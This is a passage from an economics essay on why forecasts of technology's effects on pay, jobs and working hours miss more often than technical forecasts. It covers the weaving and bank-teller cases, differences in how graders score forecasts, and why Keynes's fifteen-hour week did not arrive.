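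One limit of the model is that new technology can make graduates or other workers more productive but cannot take a task away from them. In *What Does Human Capital Do?*, Acemoglu and Autor (2012) largely accepted Goldin and Katz's account but argued that economists should separate workers' skills from the tasks they perform, because technology and the supply of skills both change who does which task. Studying tasks reveals further market responses that a technical forecast leaves out.

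### How much more customers buy

A machine that halves the work in each unit of a product may seem bound to halve the jobs. That is true only if customers buy the same amount as before. If competition brings the price down, they usually buy more, and the price elasticity of demand measures by how much. Suppose labour is the only cost, so that when the work in each unit halves, the price halves too:

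| Price elasticity of demand | Units sold | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | down 29% |
| 1 | 2 times as many | unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times as many | doubled |

An engineer who predicted the machine exactly would still not know whether jobs would fall by a quarter or double.

The economist James Bessen's *Learning by Doing* (2015) uses weaving to show how large this response can be. It reports that nineteenth-century inventions removed about 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the United States had about four times as many factory weavers in 1900 as in 1830. Most people at the start of the century owned few clothes, so they bought far more cloth once it became cheap. In the twentieth century people already had plenty, so further price cuts increased sales by less, and better machinery reduced employment. The price elasticity of demand for cloth had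 changed over time, as the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers also seems to have done, although the first fell and the second seems to have risen. Employment totals also don't show who held the jobs, as the fate of Britain's handloom weavers illustrates.

Bessen's other well-known example is the bank teller. American banks had installed about 400,000 cash machines by 2010, and the machines took over much of the tellers' routine work. But the number of tellers rose from roughly 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, because cash machines made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004 the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to 13, but the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent, so they still employed about 93 per cent as many tellers in total. Tellers spent more of their time on selling and advice.

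The example is often oversimplified. Cheaper technology was not the only cause, because governments also relaxed the rules on where banks could open branches. Total American employment rose by about 40 per cent over those 30 years, so tellers became a smaller part of the workforce even while their numbers grew. After 2010 the number of tellers fell by more than a third, to about 350,000 in 2023, as customers moved to online and mobile banking and banks closed branches. Anyone who predicted in 1980 that cash machines would eliminate tellers was wrong for 30 years, but anyone who concluded from this in 2010 that tellers were safe from automation was wrong within a decade.

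The cloth and teller figures do not measure pay, which can fall while jobs increase, as in the example of the untrained aircraft mechanics.

### Work that did not exist before

Forecasts of automation usually begin with a list of existing jobs, as Frey and Osborne's did. Even a perfect forecast of that kind leaves out the jobs that appear later. *New Frontiers* (2024), by Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, estimates that about 60 per cent of workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. It identifies the new titles, such as wind turbine technician, by comparing successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of the job titles that people report, which is updated every ten years or so.

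The estimate probably exaggerates how unfamiliar these jobs would seem to someone from 1940, because some new titles must be new names for old work and others describe a speciality within an older occupation. Still, a forecaster in 1940 who correctly named every occupation that machines would shrink would have said little about where most people would work in 2018.

Predicting what the new jobs would pay would have been even harder. Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared mainly in middle-paid production and office jobs. Since then, more of it has been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. The economists also compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. New job titles tended to appear where inventions added to what an occupation could produce, but not where they took over its existing tasks. Forecasters can look for this pattern only once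 the patents exist.

### Gains that go to customers

The workers who use a technology and the firms that invented it may not be its largest beneficiaries. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2.2 per cent of the total gain from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He reasoned that innovators who keep some of the gain cut prices by less than their costs fall, and so earn extra profit until competitors catch up.

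Innovators capture an estimated 7 per cent of the gain from an innovation at first, and their extra profit then shrinks by an estimated 20 per cent a year. Suppose an innovation is worth £100 a year to society for ever. The innovator gets £7 in the first year, £5.60 in the second, £4.48 in the third and so on. At a discount rate of 9 per cent a year, the whole gain is worth £1,111 today and the innovator's share is worth £24, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

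Most of the rest reaches customers as lower prices. This seriously challenges the bargaining view, because workers can gain a great deal from a technology without any bargaining power in the industry that adopts it. A cleaner whose pay never changes is better off when cloth, light or telephone calls become cheaper. Most of the gain from making computers more cheaply also reached people through lower prices.

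The 2 per cent is an average for the American business economy, and an innovator with a strong patent or a product that is hard to copy may keep much more. It covers only innovators' extra profit, which is part of what owners of capital receive, so the other 98 per cent does not necessarily all go to labour. The data end in 2001, around the time the American labour share began its steeper fall. Applying the figure to a new technology means assuming that rivals will catch up as quickly as they did in the past.

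Customers do not share the gain equally either. When a product gets cheaper, the people who spend a lot on it benefit most. Cheaper computers, for example, do little for people who spend most of their income on rent. A forecast of who gains therefore has to account for what people buy as well as what they earn.

### Where the two views meet

The two views partly overlap. A bargained wage depends on market conditions, because the product's price affects the value of what a worker produces and demand from other employers affects the worker's outside option. Market competition depends partly on government rules about patents, licences and mergers.

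Economists who use the supply-and-demand model have generally accepted that institutions also affect wages. *Changes in the Wage Structure and Earnings Inequality* (Katz and Autor, 1999) explained wages through supply, demand and institutions together. Autor and colleagues named strong unions and wartime wage controls as likely reasons the college wage premium fell in the 1940s. They named union pay gains and higher minimum wages as likely reasons it continued to fall in the late 1970s. Neither explanation fits a model that includes only supply and a steady trend in technology.

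Institutions may also explain part of the failure after 1992. The federal minimum wage stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose, which lowered the real pay of the least educated workers and widened the premium. An equation that omits the minimum wage would treat that widening as an effect of technology and project it into the next decade. Vogel (2022), in *The Race Between Education, Technology, and Institutions*, added the minimum wage to the model and found that this improved its predictions for years outside the data used to fit it. The published version, *The Race Between Education, Technology, and the Minimum Wage* (2025), makes a more modest claim in its summary, that minimum wages "play a role" in the premium, and does not mention the better predictions.

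A model of this kind still gives only a conditional forecast. Someone using it in 1992 would have needed to predict what Congress would do about the minimum wage, how many people would go to university and how fast demand for graduates would grow. Bargaining theorists expect the largest errors in the minimum wage prediction, and market theorists expect them in the demand prediction. Francis argues that the trend in the Katz and Murphy equation includes the effects of unions, pay norms and the minimum wage as well as technology, so a wrong trend cannot by itself show which side is right.

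## The view that the gap comes from how forecasts are chosen and scored

Both of these views assume that forecasts of who benefits really are worse than forecasts of technology. A sceptic would reply that the difference may come from how people choose and score old forecasts. Forecasters might be about as good at judging who will gain as at judging what machines will do, even though their records on the two look very different.

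### Which forecasts people remember

People still quote Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week because it was so wrong, but few quote the 1966 American commission that correctly predicted technology would not cause mass unemployment. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on hand-picked examples. Writers who think it works list forecasts that look prescient, while writers who doubt it list embarrassing failures. If people writing about technology mostly pick successes and people writing about wages and work mostly pick failures, technology forecasts will look more accurate whether or not they are.

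This effect could be large. Suppose forecasters make 100 technical forecasts and 100 forecasts of who benefits, and 40 of each come true. If people remember half of the technical hits and a quarter of the technical misses, they recall 20 hits and 15 misses, a hit rate of 57 per cent. If they remember a quarter of the hits and half of the misses about who benefits, they recall 10 hits and 30 misses, a hit rate of 25 per cent.

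Graders can also overlook forecasts that came true. Gavin Leech, whose consultancy Arb graded hundreds of old predictions by science-fiction writers, often smirked at a claim and then realised that it had come true under another name. But many of those predictions were about technology. Overlooking them makes technical forecasters look worse than they were, which would hide a gap instead of creating one.

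Forecasters also select among their own predictions. The software engineer Dan Luu points out that a futurist can make 500 predictions, get 20 right and become famous for those 20, despite a hit rate of 4 per cent.

The scored collections avoid most of this because the graders take forecasts from whole documents. However, Mullins could establish the outcome of only 57 per cent of the forecasts that were specific enough to check. Mullins also excluded any forecast of the form "because of X, Y will happen" as unverifiable. This removed at most eight forecasts, but claims that a technology will raise or lower somebody's pay often take this form.

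### Dates for machines, levels for pay

Many technical forecasters predict only that something will exist by a certain date. Forecasts of pay or hours usually concern what is typical across a whole country, which is harder to get right. Mullins gives the example of flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not.

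Mullins's scoring rule adds to the difference because it measures error in years, allowing nine either way for a forecast made 30 years ahead. If a device's price falls by 10 per cent a year, it changes by a factor of about 2.6 in nine years, so a 30-year forecast of the price can be wrong by that much in either direction and still pass. The American labour share fell by an average of about 0.12 percentage points a year between 1972 and 2016. At that steady pace it changes by only 1.1 points in nine years, so a 30-year forecast that is two points out fails, though many people would call it a good forecast.

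If a forecaster predicted a growth rate for a range of years, Mullins also required growth to match that rate in every year of the range. A forecast of average growth over a decade could therefore fail because of one recession, even if the average was right.

Graders of distributional forecasts must then choose among rival measures:

- **Price index.** Hourly pay in 2015, relative to 1973, comes out about 28 per cent higher if the grader adjusts it by the prices of what the American economy produced instead of the prices of what workers bought. This follows from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for the gap between pay and productivity.
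- **Pay or total compensation.** A forecast of "wages" may or may not include employers' contributions to health insurance and pensions.
- **The self-employed.** A measure of the labour share may or may not include an estimate of what their work earns.

A grader who chose the measure after seeing the results could often turn a miss into a hit, or the reverse.

However, neither kind of forecast has to take its usual form. A 1977 forecast set a level, predicting that the average American car would get 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, while Kuznets's readers predicted only a direction for inequality. Vague wording can also make a technical forecast impossible to score. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and whether it came true depends entirely on what counts as reliable.

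### How much depends on the grader

Three graders have marked *The Year 2000*, and their results differ widely. Albright's panel passed about 45 of 100 technical innovations. Mullins passed 12 of 32 forecasts, or 37.5 per cent. The software developer Leonard Richardson marked 135 and found 27 hits and 22 partial hits. His hit rate is 20 per cent if partial hits count for nothing, 28 per cent if they count as half, and 36 per cent if they count in full.

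The three assessments scored different sets of forecasts. Mullins's sample included forecasts of population and the labour force, while Albright's panel judged only technical innovations. Mullins's sample also had only 32 forecasts, so chance alone could move its figure by about 17 points either way, and it does not really conflict with Albright's.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting rapid progress in computing, has a far more disputed record. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and 12 more as essentially correct, or 86 per cent. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, judged each prediction exactly as written, and counted 4 of 59 as correct, or 7 per cent. Including some doubtful cases would change the count to 7 of 62.

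Luu scored in two ways the nine checkable forecasts that Steve Yegge, a programmer, published in 2004. Of the nine, 4.5 were right as written, and seven or eight were right about the direction. The grader and the forecasts stayed the same, so the difference comes from the scoring rule.

| Forecasts | Grader and rule | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| *The Year 2000*, 100 innovations | Albright's panel, average grade | about 45% |
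| *The Year 2000*, 32 forecasts | Mullins, within 30% of the horizon | 37.5% |
| *The Year 2000*, 135 forecasts | Richardson, full hits only | 20% |
| *The Year 2000*, 135 forecasts | Richardson, full and partial hits | 36% |
| Kurzweil, 147 forecasts | Diamandis, near misses included | 86% |
| Kurzweil, 59 forecasts | Luu, as written | 7% |
| Yegge, 9 forecasts | Luu, as written | 50% |
| Yegge, 9 forecasts | Luu, right direction | 78–89% |

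Even people who agree on the grades can reach different scores, depending on how they combine them. In another exercise, volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 from 1 (true) to 5 (false). *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply to Luu, counted three predictions as true if the average grade had to be below 1.5, eight if the average had to be below 2, six if the median had to be 1, and 14 if the most common grade had to be 1. The most common grade for a prediction about cochlear implants was 1, but its average was about 2.5, probably because the volunteers interpreted "widely used" differently.

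The reply also objects to treating all misses alike. If someone in 1960 predicted an unlikely event for 2010 and it happened in 2011, the forecast was wrong, but not in the same way as a prediction for 1965 that has still not come true.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, judged futurists more favourably in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He chose three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because he wanted forecasters who were not remembered for their accuracy. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35 per cent of the time, mostly on forecasts looking 30 years or more ahead.

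Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for "fine". Luu replies that these percentages leave out near misses, which Luu would count as misses, and that some of the hits said only that something might happen. Other grading mistakes counted against the writers. A reader of Karnofsky's article pointed out that the graders had marked Heinlein wrong for predicting in 1949 that space travel was much less than fifty years away, although the first person went into space in 1961.

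The 2026 State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded ten of its predictions from the year before as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The hit rate is 20 per cent if partial hits count as misses and 70 per cent if they count as hits.

These disagreements rule out comparing one grader's technical forecasts with another's economic ones, but they affect comparisons within one collection much less. Mullins's team applied the same rules to technology and to the economy, and strict rules would lower both hit rates. The rules could produce the gap only if they were stricter for economic forecasts, as the leeway in years and the rule on growth probably were.

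### When one forecast depends on another

A forecast of a technology's effects usually needs the technical forecast to be right first. If a forecaster expects robots to replace warehouse workers by 2000 and nobody builds the robots, the forecast about the workers will probably fail too, however well the forecaster understands the labour market. The chance that an effect forecast comes true is:

(chance that the technology arrives) × (chance that the effect follows) + (chance that the technology does not arrive) × (chance that the effect happens anyway)

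Mullins found that 37 per cent of technical forecasts came true. Suppose that half of the effect forecasts come true when the technology arrives, and none when it does not. The hit rate for effect forecasts is then 0.37 × 0.5, or about 18 per cent, which matches the rate for economic forecasts. These forecasters would be better at predicting effects once the technology arrives (50 per cent) than at predicting the technology (37 per cent), but their effect forecasts would come true half as often as their technical ones.

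This is an illustration, because Mullins's economic forecasts were largely about the size of national economies, not the consequences of the technologies on the other list. The figure of one half is also an assumption. If a tenth of the forecast effects happen even when the technology does not arrive, only about a third need to happen when it does to produce the same 18 or 19 per cent. Existing collections cannot be used to tell whether a half or a third is closer to the truth, because nobody has linked each effect forecast to the technical forecast behind it.

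Compounding does not make forecasts of who benefits any more reliable for someone who has to use them, but it does suggest stating them conditionally. Armstrong and Sotala's classification of AI predictions includes one from the economist Robin Hanson, that if people build a human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run, it will cause mass unemployment. A grader should score that forecast only if somebody builds such an AI.

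Compounding also cannot explain the best-known misses. Keynes was about right on output, and Kuznets's readers were right about growth, so their forecasts of working hours and inequality failed for other reasons.

### What the forecasters wanted

Forecasters often have reasons to say something other than what they think most likely. The roboticist Brooks (2020) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that people were calling many things imminent because they feared or desired them. The fears included the end of truck drivers' jobs and of all manual labour, and the desires included safe roads and a human refuge on Mars. In these examples, the fears are about who loses and the desires are about technology.

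Someone raising an alarm has reason to describe the worst case. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When that did not happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", and later denied having made predictions at all. Several of the best-known forecasts of who gains from a technology were also arguments for action. Marx and Engels wanted a revolution, and the signatories of *The Triple Revolution* wanted a guaranteed income. A collection of such forecasts would show how often warnings come true rather than how well anyone can predict pay.

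But sellers of technology also exaggerate. Luu found that futurists used their past successes to sell their next predictions, and that well-known pessimists were no more accurate than optimists. Such motives therefore make both kinds of forecast less accurate, and nobody has measured which is affected more. According to Muehlhauser, most long-range forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check the results.

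### Where the sceptic's case falls short

Wise found the gap between predictions of effects and predictions of technology within a single collection, so selective memory and differences between graders cannot easily explain it. Compounding could still contribute to the gap, because the effects depended on the technologies, and the two kinds of prediction may also have had different targets.

Official forecasts are less open to these objections. The Congressional Budget Office publishes its errors, flattering or not, uses fixed definitions and has no product to sell. Even so, its forecasts of wages as a share of output were too high on average, and the Social Security actuaries made a similar mistake about the taxed share of earnings. Compounding does not explain these errors well either, because both organisations forecast the share itself, and their forecasts would have been wrong even if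 they had known output exactly.

Official technical forecasts have also repeatedly missed in the same direction, as the International Energy Agency's solar power projections did for nearly two decades. The official record therefore shows that forecasts of who benefits can keep missing for years, but not that they miss more often or by more than technical forecasts.

In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser describes his impression, from reading many old predictions and histories of invention, that futurists judge fairly well what will be technically possible but show little ability to predict the long-term social consequences or which products will sell. He says a systematic survey would be needed to confirm it. The impression is open to all the problems of memory and selection that the sceptic describes.

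### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would compare pairs of forecasts, one about a technology and one about who benefits from it, made by the same author at the same time for the same future year. This would remove differences in ability, motive and horizon between the two kinds of forecast.

A few such pairs exist. Besides listing innovations, Kahn and Wiener predicted that Americans would work 26 hours a week by 2020. The average was nearly 35 hours in 2018 (Borden 2020, *So how did these predictions for 2020 work out*). Keynes and Herbert Simon each left a pair too, and their pairs point in opposite directions. We know of these pairs because their authors were famous, so a real test would need every pair from a set of documents that researchers chose before looking at any outcomes.

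The margin of error would have to be equally strict for both kinds of forecast. One way to do this is to count a forecast as a success if it comes closer to the outcome than a simple baseline, such as the continuation of the recent trend. A forecaster of chip prices would then get no credit for predicting a fall that only continued the trend, and a forecast of the labour share that missed by two points would still succeed if the trend missed by four. The researchers would also have to choose the price index and the definition of pay in advance.

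Where no trend data exist, researchers could use questions with a fixed set of answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether a country's economic growth would accelerate, decelerate or stay about the same, so a random guess had a one in three chance of being right. Researchers could ask the same kind of question about the cost of a machine and the pay of the people who use it. The chance of a lucky guess matters because it can change with the scoring rule. In Mullins's figures, widening the leeway from 30 to 60 per cent of the horizon raises a random guess's chance of success from 21 to 39 per cent.

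Suppose that researchers collected 100 pairs and got these results:

| | Distributional forecast right | Distributional forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical forecast right** | 20 | 25 |
| **Technical forecast wrong** | 10 | 45 |

The technical forecasts would be right 45 per cent of the time and the distributional ones 30 per cent. To test whether the difference was due to chance, the researchers would look only at the 35 pairs in which exactly one forecast was right. The technical forecast would be right in 25 of these and the distributional one in 10. If the two kinds were equally reliable and the pairs independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in sixty.

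The top row deals with compounding. Where the technology arrived as predicted, 20 of the 45 distributional forecasts were right (44 per cent), almost the same as the technical hit rate. On those figures, forecasters would miss more often on who gains mainly because they had misjudged the technology. If only 5 of the 45 had been right, forecasters would have misjudged wages and hours even when they were right about the technology, and the explanation would have to come from institutions or markets.

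## Why the fifteen-hour week did not arrive

Keynes forecast both living standards and working hours for the same date, and few such matched pairs of forecasts exist. People in rich countries now have roughly the income he expected, but they still work much longer than fifteen hours a week. Each rival explanation for bad distributional forecasts offers a reason for the long hours, so they are a good case for comparing the explanations.

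### What Keynes and others forecast

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes wrote "I would predict" that living standards would be four to eight times as high after a hundred years. He was more casual about hours. He thought people would have trouble filling their time and would need a little work to be contented. Working three hours a day, or fifteen a week, might put off this problem for a long time. Fifteen hours was his guess at how much work people would want, not how much the economy would need. Crafts notes that the essay began as a talk for schoolboys and that Keynes was clearly writing about men. Keynes did not mention holidays or retirement.

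Many others made similar forecasts. The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* quotes several that the American economist Stuart Chase collected in 1934, and more followed after the Second World War:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Charles Steinmetz, electrical engineer | A two-hour day |
| The technocrats, who wanted engineers to run the economy | 16 hours a week, with $20,000 a year for every family |
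| Harold Rugg, *The Great Technology* | 16 to 20 hours a week, with a minimum living standard 10 to 20 times that of 1929 |
| Walter Polakov | 24 hours a week, 50 weeks a year |
| Joseph Stalin, 1952 | A five-hour day |
| Jean Fourastié, French economist | A working life of 40,000 hours by early in the 21st century |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | 26 hours a week by 2020 |

The source for Stalin's aim is *Viewpoint* (2018), an article on AI and labour. Fourastié forecast a working life of 40,000 hours, or about 19 hours a week over a 40-year career. In *Working Less and Living Longer* (1995), Ausubel and Grübler judged that forecast several decades too early.

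It is unclear how many of these people were really predicting shorter hours. The Roots of Progress suggests that some of the forecasts in Chase's book may have been illustrations of how much industry could produce if better organised. Chase was arguing that central planning could end waste.

### Income and hours since 1929

The table gives average yearly hours per worker, including part-timers. The 1929 figures come from Ausubel and Grübler. The later ones are OECD figures from *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), published by JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute.

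| Country | Hours in 1929 | Hours in 1985 | Hours in 2024 | 2024 hours spread over 52 weeks | Income per person, 2018 compared with 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,342 | 1,882 | 1,796 | 34.5 | 4.6 times |
| Britain | 2,286 | 1,613 | 1,512 | 29.1 | 4.3 times |
| France | 2,297 | 1,654 | 1,491 | 28.7 | 5.1 times |
| Germany | 2,284 | 1,666 | 1,331 | 25.6 | 7.2 times |

Income reached Keynes's range in all four countries. The income multiples use prices that economists have adjusted to compare countries. National statistics give higher multiples for Britain and the United States.

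The hours are less certain. The series Ausubel and Grübler used puts American hours at 1,608 in 1987, about 270 below the OECD's figure for 1985, so the fall since 1929 could be much larger than the table implies. JILPT also warns that the OECD figures are meant for tracking one country over time, not for comparing levels between countries.

How close a country is to a fifteen-hour week also depends on who is counted. According to *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (2024), people of working age in Britain average 19.6 hours of paid work a week if students and others without jobs are included, which is fairly close to fifteen. But the paper argues that Britain can work so little partly because it relies on imports, which take more labour to produce than Britain's own total.

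### What Keynes assumed about free time

The two forecasts together imply how strongly Keynes expected hours to respond to income. Crafts puts the average for British men at 2,500 hours in 1931, or 48 a week, and 1,840 in 2011. A fifteen-hour week is 780 hours a year. The response is:

fall in hours for each 1% rise in income = −log (new hours ÷ old hours) ÷ log (new income ÷ old income)

| | Income | Hours a year | Fall in hours for each 1% rise in income |
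|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes, lowest income forecast | 4 times | 2,500 to 780 | 0.84% |
| Keynes, middle of the range | 6 times | 2,500 to 780 | 0.65% |
| Keynes, highest income forecast | 8 times | 2,500 to 780 | 0.56% |
| British men, 1931–2011 | 5.15 times | 2,500 to 1,840 | 0.19% |

If Keynes had known exactly how much British income would rise but kept his middle assumption, he would have predicted a working week of about 17 hours for 2011. The actual figure was 35, so his mistake was about how people would use the money rather than how much they would have.

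Keynes's two forecasts, that income would rise sixfold and hours would fall by 69 per cent, also required output per hour to rise about 19 times, assuming the same share of people worked. That is 3 per cent a year for a century. In proportional terms, people would take 39 per cent of that gain as free time. Calculated the same way, British output per hour rose about sevenfold in 80 years, and men took only 16 per cent of the gain as free time. If they had worked fifteen hours a week (780 a year) in 2011 and produced as much in each hour, average income would have been about 2.2 times the 1931 level, which is what Britain had in the mid-1960s, so it is less surprising that most men worked longer.

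Keynes's assumption was plausible in 1930. British hours fell from 2,984 a year in 1870 to 2,286 in 1929, while income per person rose by somewhere between a half and three quarters. Hours therefore fell by about 0.5 to 0.65 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, close to the rate Keynes assumed. But almost half of the fall came between 1913 and 1929, when income rose by only about a tenth. Many British unions won an eight-hour day just after the First World War, and a forecaster who ignored this would have credited rising income with a change that owed a lot to politics. Between 1870 and 1913, hours fell by only 0.3 to 0.4 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. In the United States, France and Germany, where income more than doubled between 1870 and 1929, the figure for those years was about 0.25 to 0.3 percent.

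### New goods and better jobs

When hourly pay rises, workers can afford more free time (the income effect), but each hour off also costs them more in lost pay (the substitution effect). Keynes implicitly assumed that the income effect would be much stronger.

Lottery winners offer a fairly clean measure of the income effect, because a prize makes people richer without changing their hourly pay. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites two studies, which found that Swedish winners earned about 10 less, and American winners about 50 less, for every extra 100 of unearned income. So people use part of the extra money to buy free time, but spend at least half of it on other things.

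People have had many more things to buy since 1930. The Roots of Progress mentions washing machines and cars, and notes that leisure itself requires goods such as sports equipment and flights. The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman, in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015), adds goods that become necessary once everyone else has them. Nearly half of American households had a telephone in 1930, and living without one is now very difficult. Keynes distinguished the needs people feel regardless of what their neighbours have from the desire to outdo those neighbours, and he expected people to satisfy the needs fairly soon. Telephones and cars do not fit either group well, because people can need them once others have them, without wanting to outdo anybody.

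Work also became less unpleasant, and people in interesting jobs have less reason to want a short week. According to figures from the economist Robert Gordon, quoted by The Roots of Progress, farm work, manual labour and domestic service made up 47 per cent of American jobs in 1910 and 3 per cent in 2009. Managerial and professional jobs rose from 8 to 37 per cent.

Friedman doubts that these changes explain the American case. They happened gradually, but the American working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, then stopped falling. It was 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012.

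### Unequal gains

Friedman's own explanation is that Keynes was also wrong about living standards, if "the standard of life" means the income of a typical family. American median family income grew 2.8 per cent a year after inflation between 1947 and 1973, but only 0.3 per cent a year from 1973 to 2012. At the average rate for the whole period, the typical family would be about 3.5 times as rich after a century, which is below Keynes's range. Families whose incomes had almost stopped growing could not afford to work less, and the working week stopped shrinking at about the same time.

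The timing fits, but unequal gains cannot explain most of the miss. Under Keynes's middle assumption, an income 3.5 times as high would cut a 47-hour week to about 21 hours, not the actual 38. Hours were also falling too slowly before inequality rose. A steady decline to 15 hours by 2030 would have put the American week at about 30 hours in 1970, but it was 39, even though typical incomes had been growing very fast.

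British evidence also counts against Friedman. If higher income leads people to work less, the people who gained most should have cut their hours most. Crafts reports time-use diaries from 1974 and 2014 for men aged 20 to 59. Paid work rose from 37.3 to 38.7 hours a week among the more educated and fell from 41.5 to 37.1 among the less educated. Part of that fall may reflect men who could not find jobs. The rise among educated men is harder for Friedman to explain, although he could reply that they had the most interesting work.

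It is also uncertain whether the American working week stopped shrinking. In *Labor supply in the past, present, and future* (2016), Boppart and Krusell find that weekly hours for workers outside farming kept falling by about 0.2 per cent a year between 1970 and 2015. In their account, total hours per adult stayed roughly level after the war because many more women took paid jobs.

Fusion Magazine's *America is Still Working* (2024) blames slower productivity growth rather than inequality. American output per hour grew 2.5 per cent a year between 1915 and 1959 but 1.6 per cent a year between 1969 and 2019, which made a shorter week more costly to workers and employers. The slowdown probably contributed, but 1.6 per cent a year for 50 years still more than doubles output per hour, and the working week hardly changed.

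### Taxes, unions and laws

Workers in Germany and the United States produce almost the same amount per hour. *The countries that work the most hours produce the least per hour* (Olson, 2026) puts the figures at about $98 in Germany and $97 in the United States. Yet the average American worked 465 more hours than the average German in 2024, or about nine more a week. In 1973 Americans worked less than Germans, at 1,717 hours against 1,804, according to Ausubel and Grübler. Between 1985 and 2024, yearly hours fell by 20 per cent in Germany, 10 per cent in France, 6 per cent in Britain and 5 per cent in the United States. Someone who had predicted technology and productivity perfectly would still have needed to explain these differences in hours.

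Boppart and Krusell report that the economist Edward Prescott attributed the gap in working hours between Americans and Europeans to taxes, which reduce what a worker keeps from an extra hour. If the hour earns €30, a worker keeps €18 when taxes take 40 per cent and €12 when they take 60 per cent, so a European facing the higher rate gets a third less for working that hour.

In a 2005 paper summarised in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote attributed most of the difference in working hours between the United States and Europe to unions and regulation. Unions in declining European industries campaigned for shorter hours under the slogan "work less, work all", hoping to share out the remaining jobs, and governments wrote many of their demands into law.

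The effects of taxes and union rules are hard to separate because both changed over the same decades, and in only a few countries. But much of the European reduction came in forms that workers seldom arrange individually, which favours the union account. Olson notes that European Union law requires at least four weeks of paid holiday, while American federal law requires none. Four 40-hour weeks are 160 hours, about a third of the gap in annual working hours between Germany and the United States, although many American employers give paid holidays voluntarily. In 2018 the German metalworkers' union IG Metall won its members the right to work 28 hours a week for up to two years. Taxes may still have contributed indirectly, because a union has more reason to ask for time off if the government takes much of every pay rise.

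Sudden changes in hours also suggest that politics mattered. French workers averaged 2,297 hours in 1929 and 1,848 in 1938, two years after a left-wing government introduced a forty-hour week and paid holidays. British hours barely changed over the same years, and German hours rose slightly. The Depression explains some of the French fall, and hours recovered a little after the war, but they never returned to their 1929 level.

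The United States came close to a similar change. In April 1933 the Senate passed Hugo Black's bill to ban interstate trade in goods made by people who worked more than 30 hours a week. President Roosevelt did not support it, and it never became law. In 1938 Congress instead set the standard week at 40 hours, where it remains.

Fusion Magazine argues that a law can shorten the week only once. Weekly hours were 14 per cent lower in 1947 than in 1929, which the 1938 law might explain, but hours had been falling for decades before it, and many employers shortened the week without being forced to. The law cannot explain the earlier decline, but by fixing the standard at 40 hours it could help to explain why the week stopped shrinking near 40.

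The breakfast cereal company Kellogg's is a smaller example. In 1930 it moved its Michigan factory from eight-hour to six-hour shifts to create more jobs. Most departments returned to eight hours after the Second World War, and the last gave up the short shift in 1985. A thirty-hour week was workable, and many of the workers liked it. But longer shifts paid more, and one company's short hours could not change what people needed to earn to live like their neighbours.

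### Free time over a whole life

Crafts defends Keynes by counting free time over a lifetime instead of a week. He starts with a man aged 20:

lifetime hours of paid work = (expected years of life − expected years of retirement) × hours worked a year

This gives (47.1 − 4.66) × 2,500, or about 106,100 hours of paid work, in 1931 and (59.4 − 16.37) × 1,840, or about 79,200 hours, in 2011. Crafts allows 16 waking hours a day and subtracts paid work. The remaining time, for leisure and unpaid work at home, rose 58 per cent, from about 169,000 hours to 268,000.

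He then estimates what Keynes would have predicted on the same basis, assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts of the 1930s foresaw. The predicted increase is 53 per cent, slightly less than the real one. About 69 per cent of the real increase came in retirement.

However, most of the extra free time came from living longer. A 20-year-old in 2011 could expect 12.3 more years of life than one in 1931, which added about 71,900 waking hours. Working fewer hours over a lifetime added only 26,900, or 27 per cent of the gain. In Crafts's version of Keynes's forecast, men would work about 70,900 fewer hours over their lifetimes, more than two and a half times the actual reduction.

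Keynes's forecast also looks worse when Crafts separates leisure from unpaid work at home. Men's lifetime leisure rose 42 per cent, against a predicted 56.5 per cent, because men did more housework as more married women took paid jobs. Keynes had no obvious reason to foresee that. The calculation does not cover women. Ausubel and Grübler estimate that the average British woman in the workforce could expect 40,500 lifetime hours of paid work in 1931 and 39,800 in 1981. Her working week shortened, but her longer career almost offset the reduction.

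Longer retirement may have kept the working week long, because people have to save for it. Crafts gives the example of a man of 55 with a pension worth two thirds of his final salary. If he works half-time until 65, he loses five years' full pay. His pension is also lower for the rest of his life, which costs him another 3.8 years' pay at 1931 life expectancy, or 6 years' pay at 2011 life expectancy.

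Lifetime leisure is also unequal, a fact lost in the average used to credit Keynes with a success. In 2011, men with degrees worked longer hours than men without qualifications, but they could expect 5.5 more years of retirement and about 42,000 more hours of leisure over their lives.

### Which account holds up

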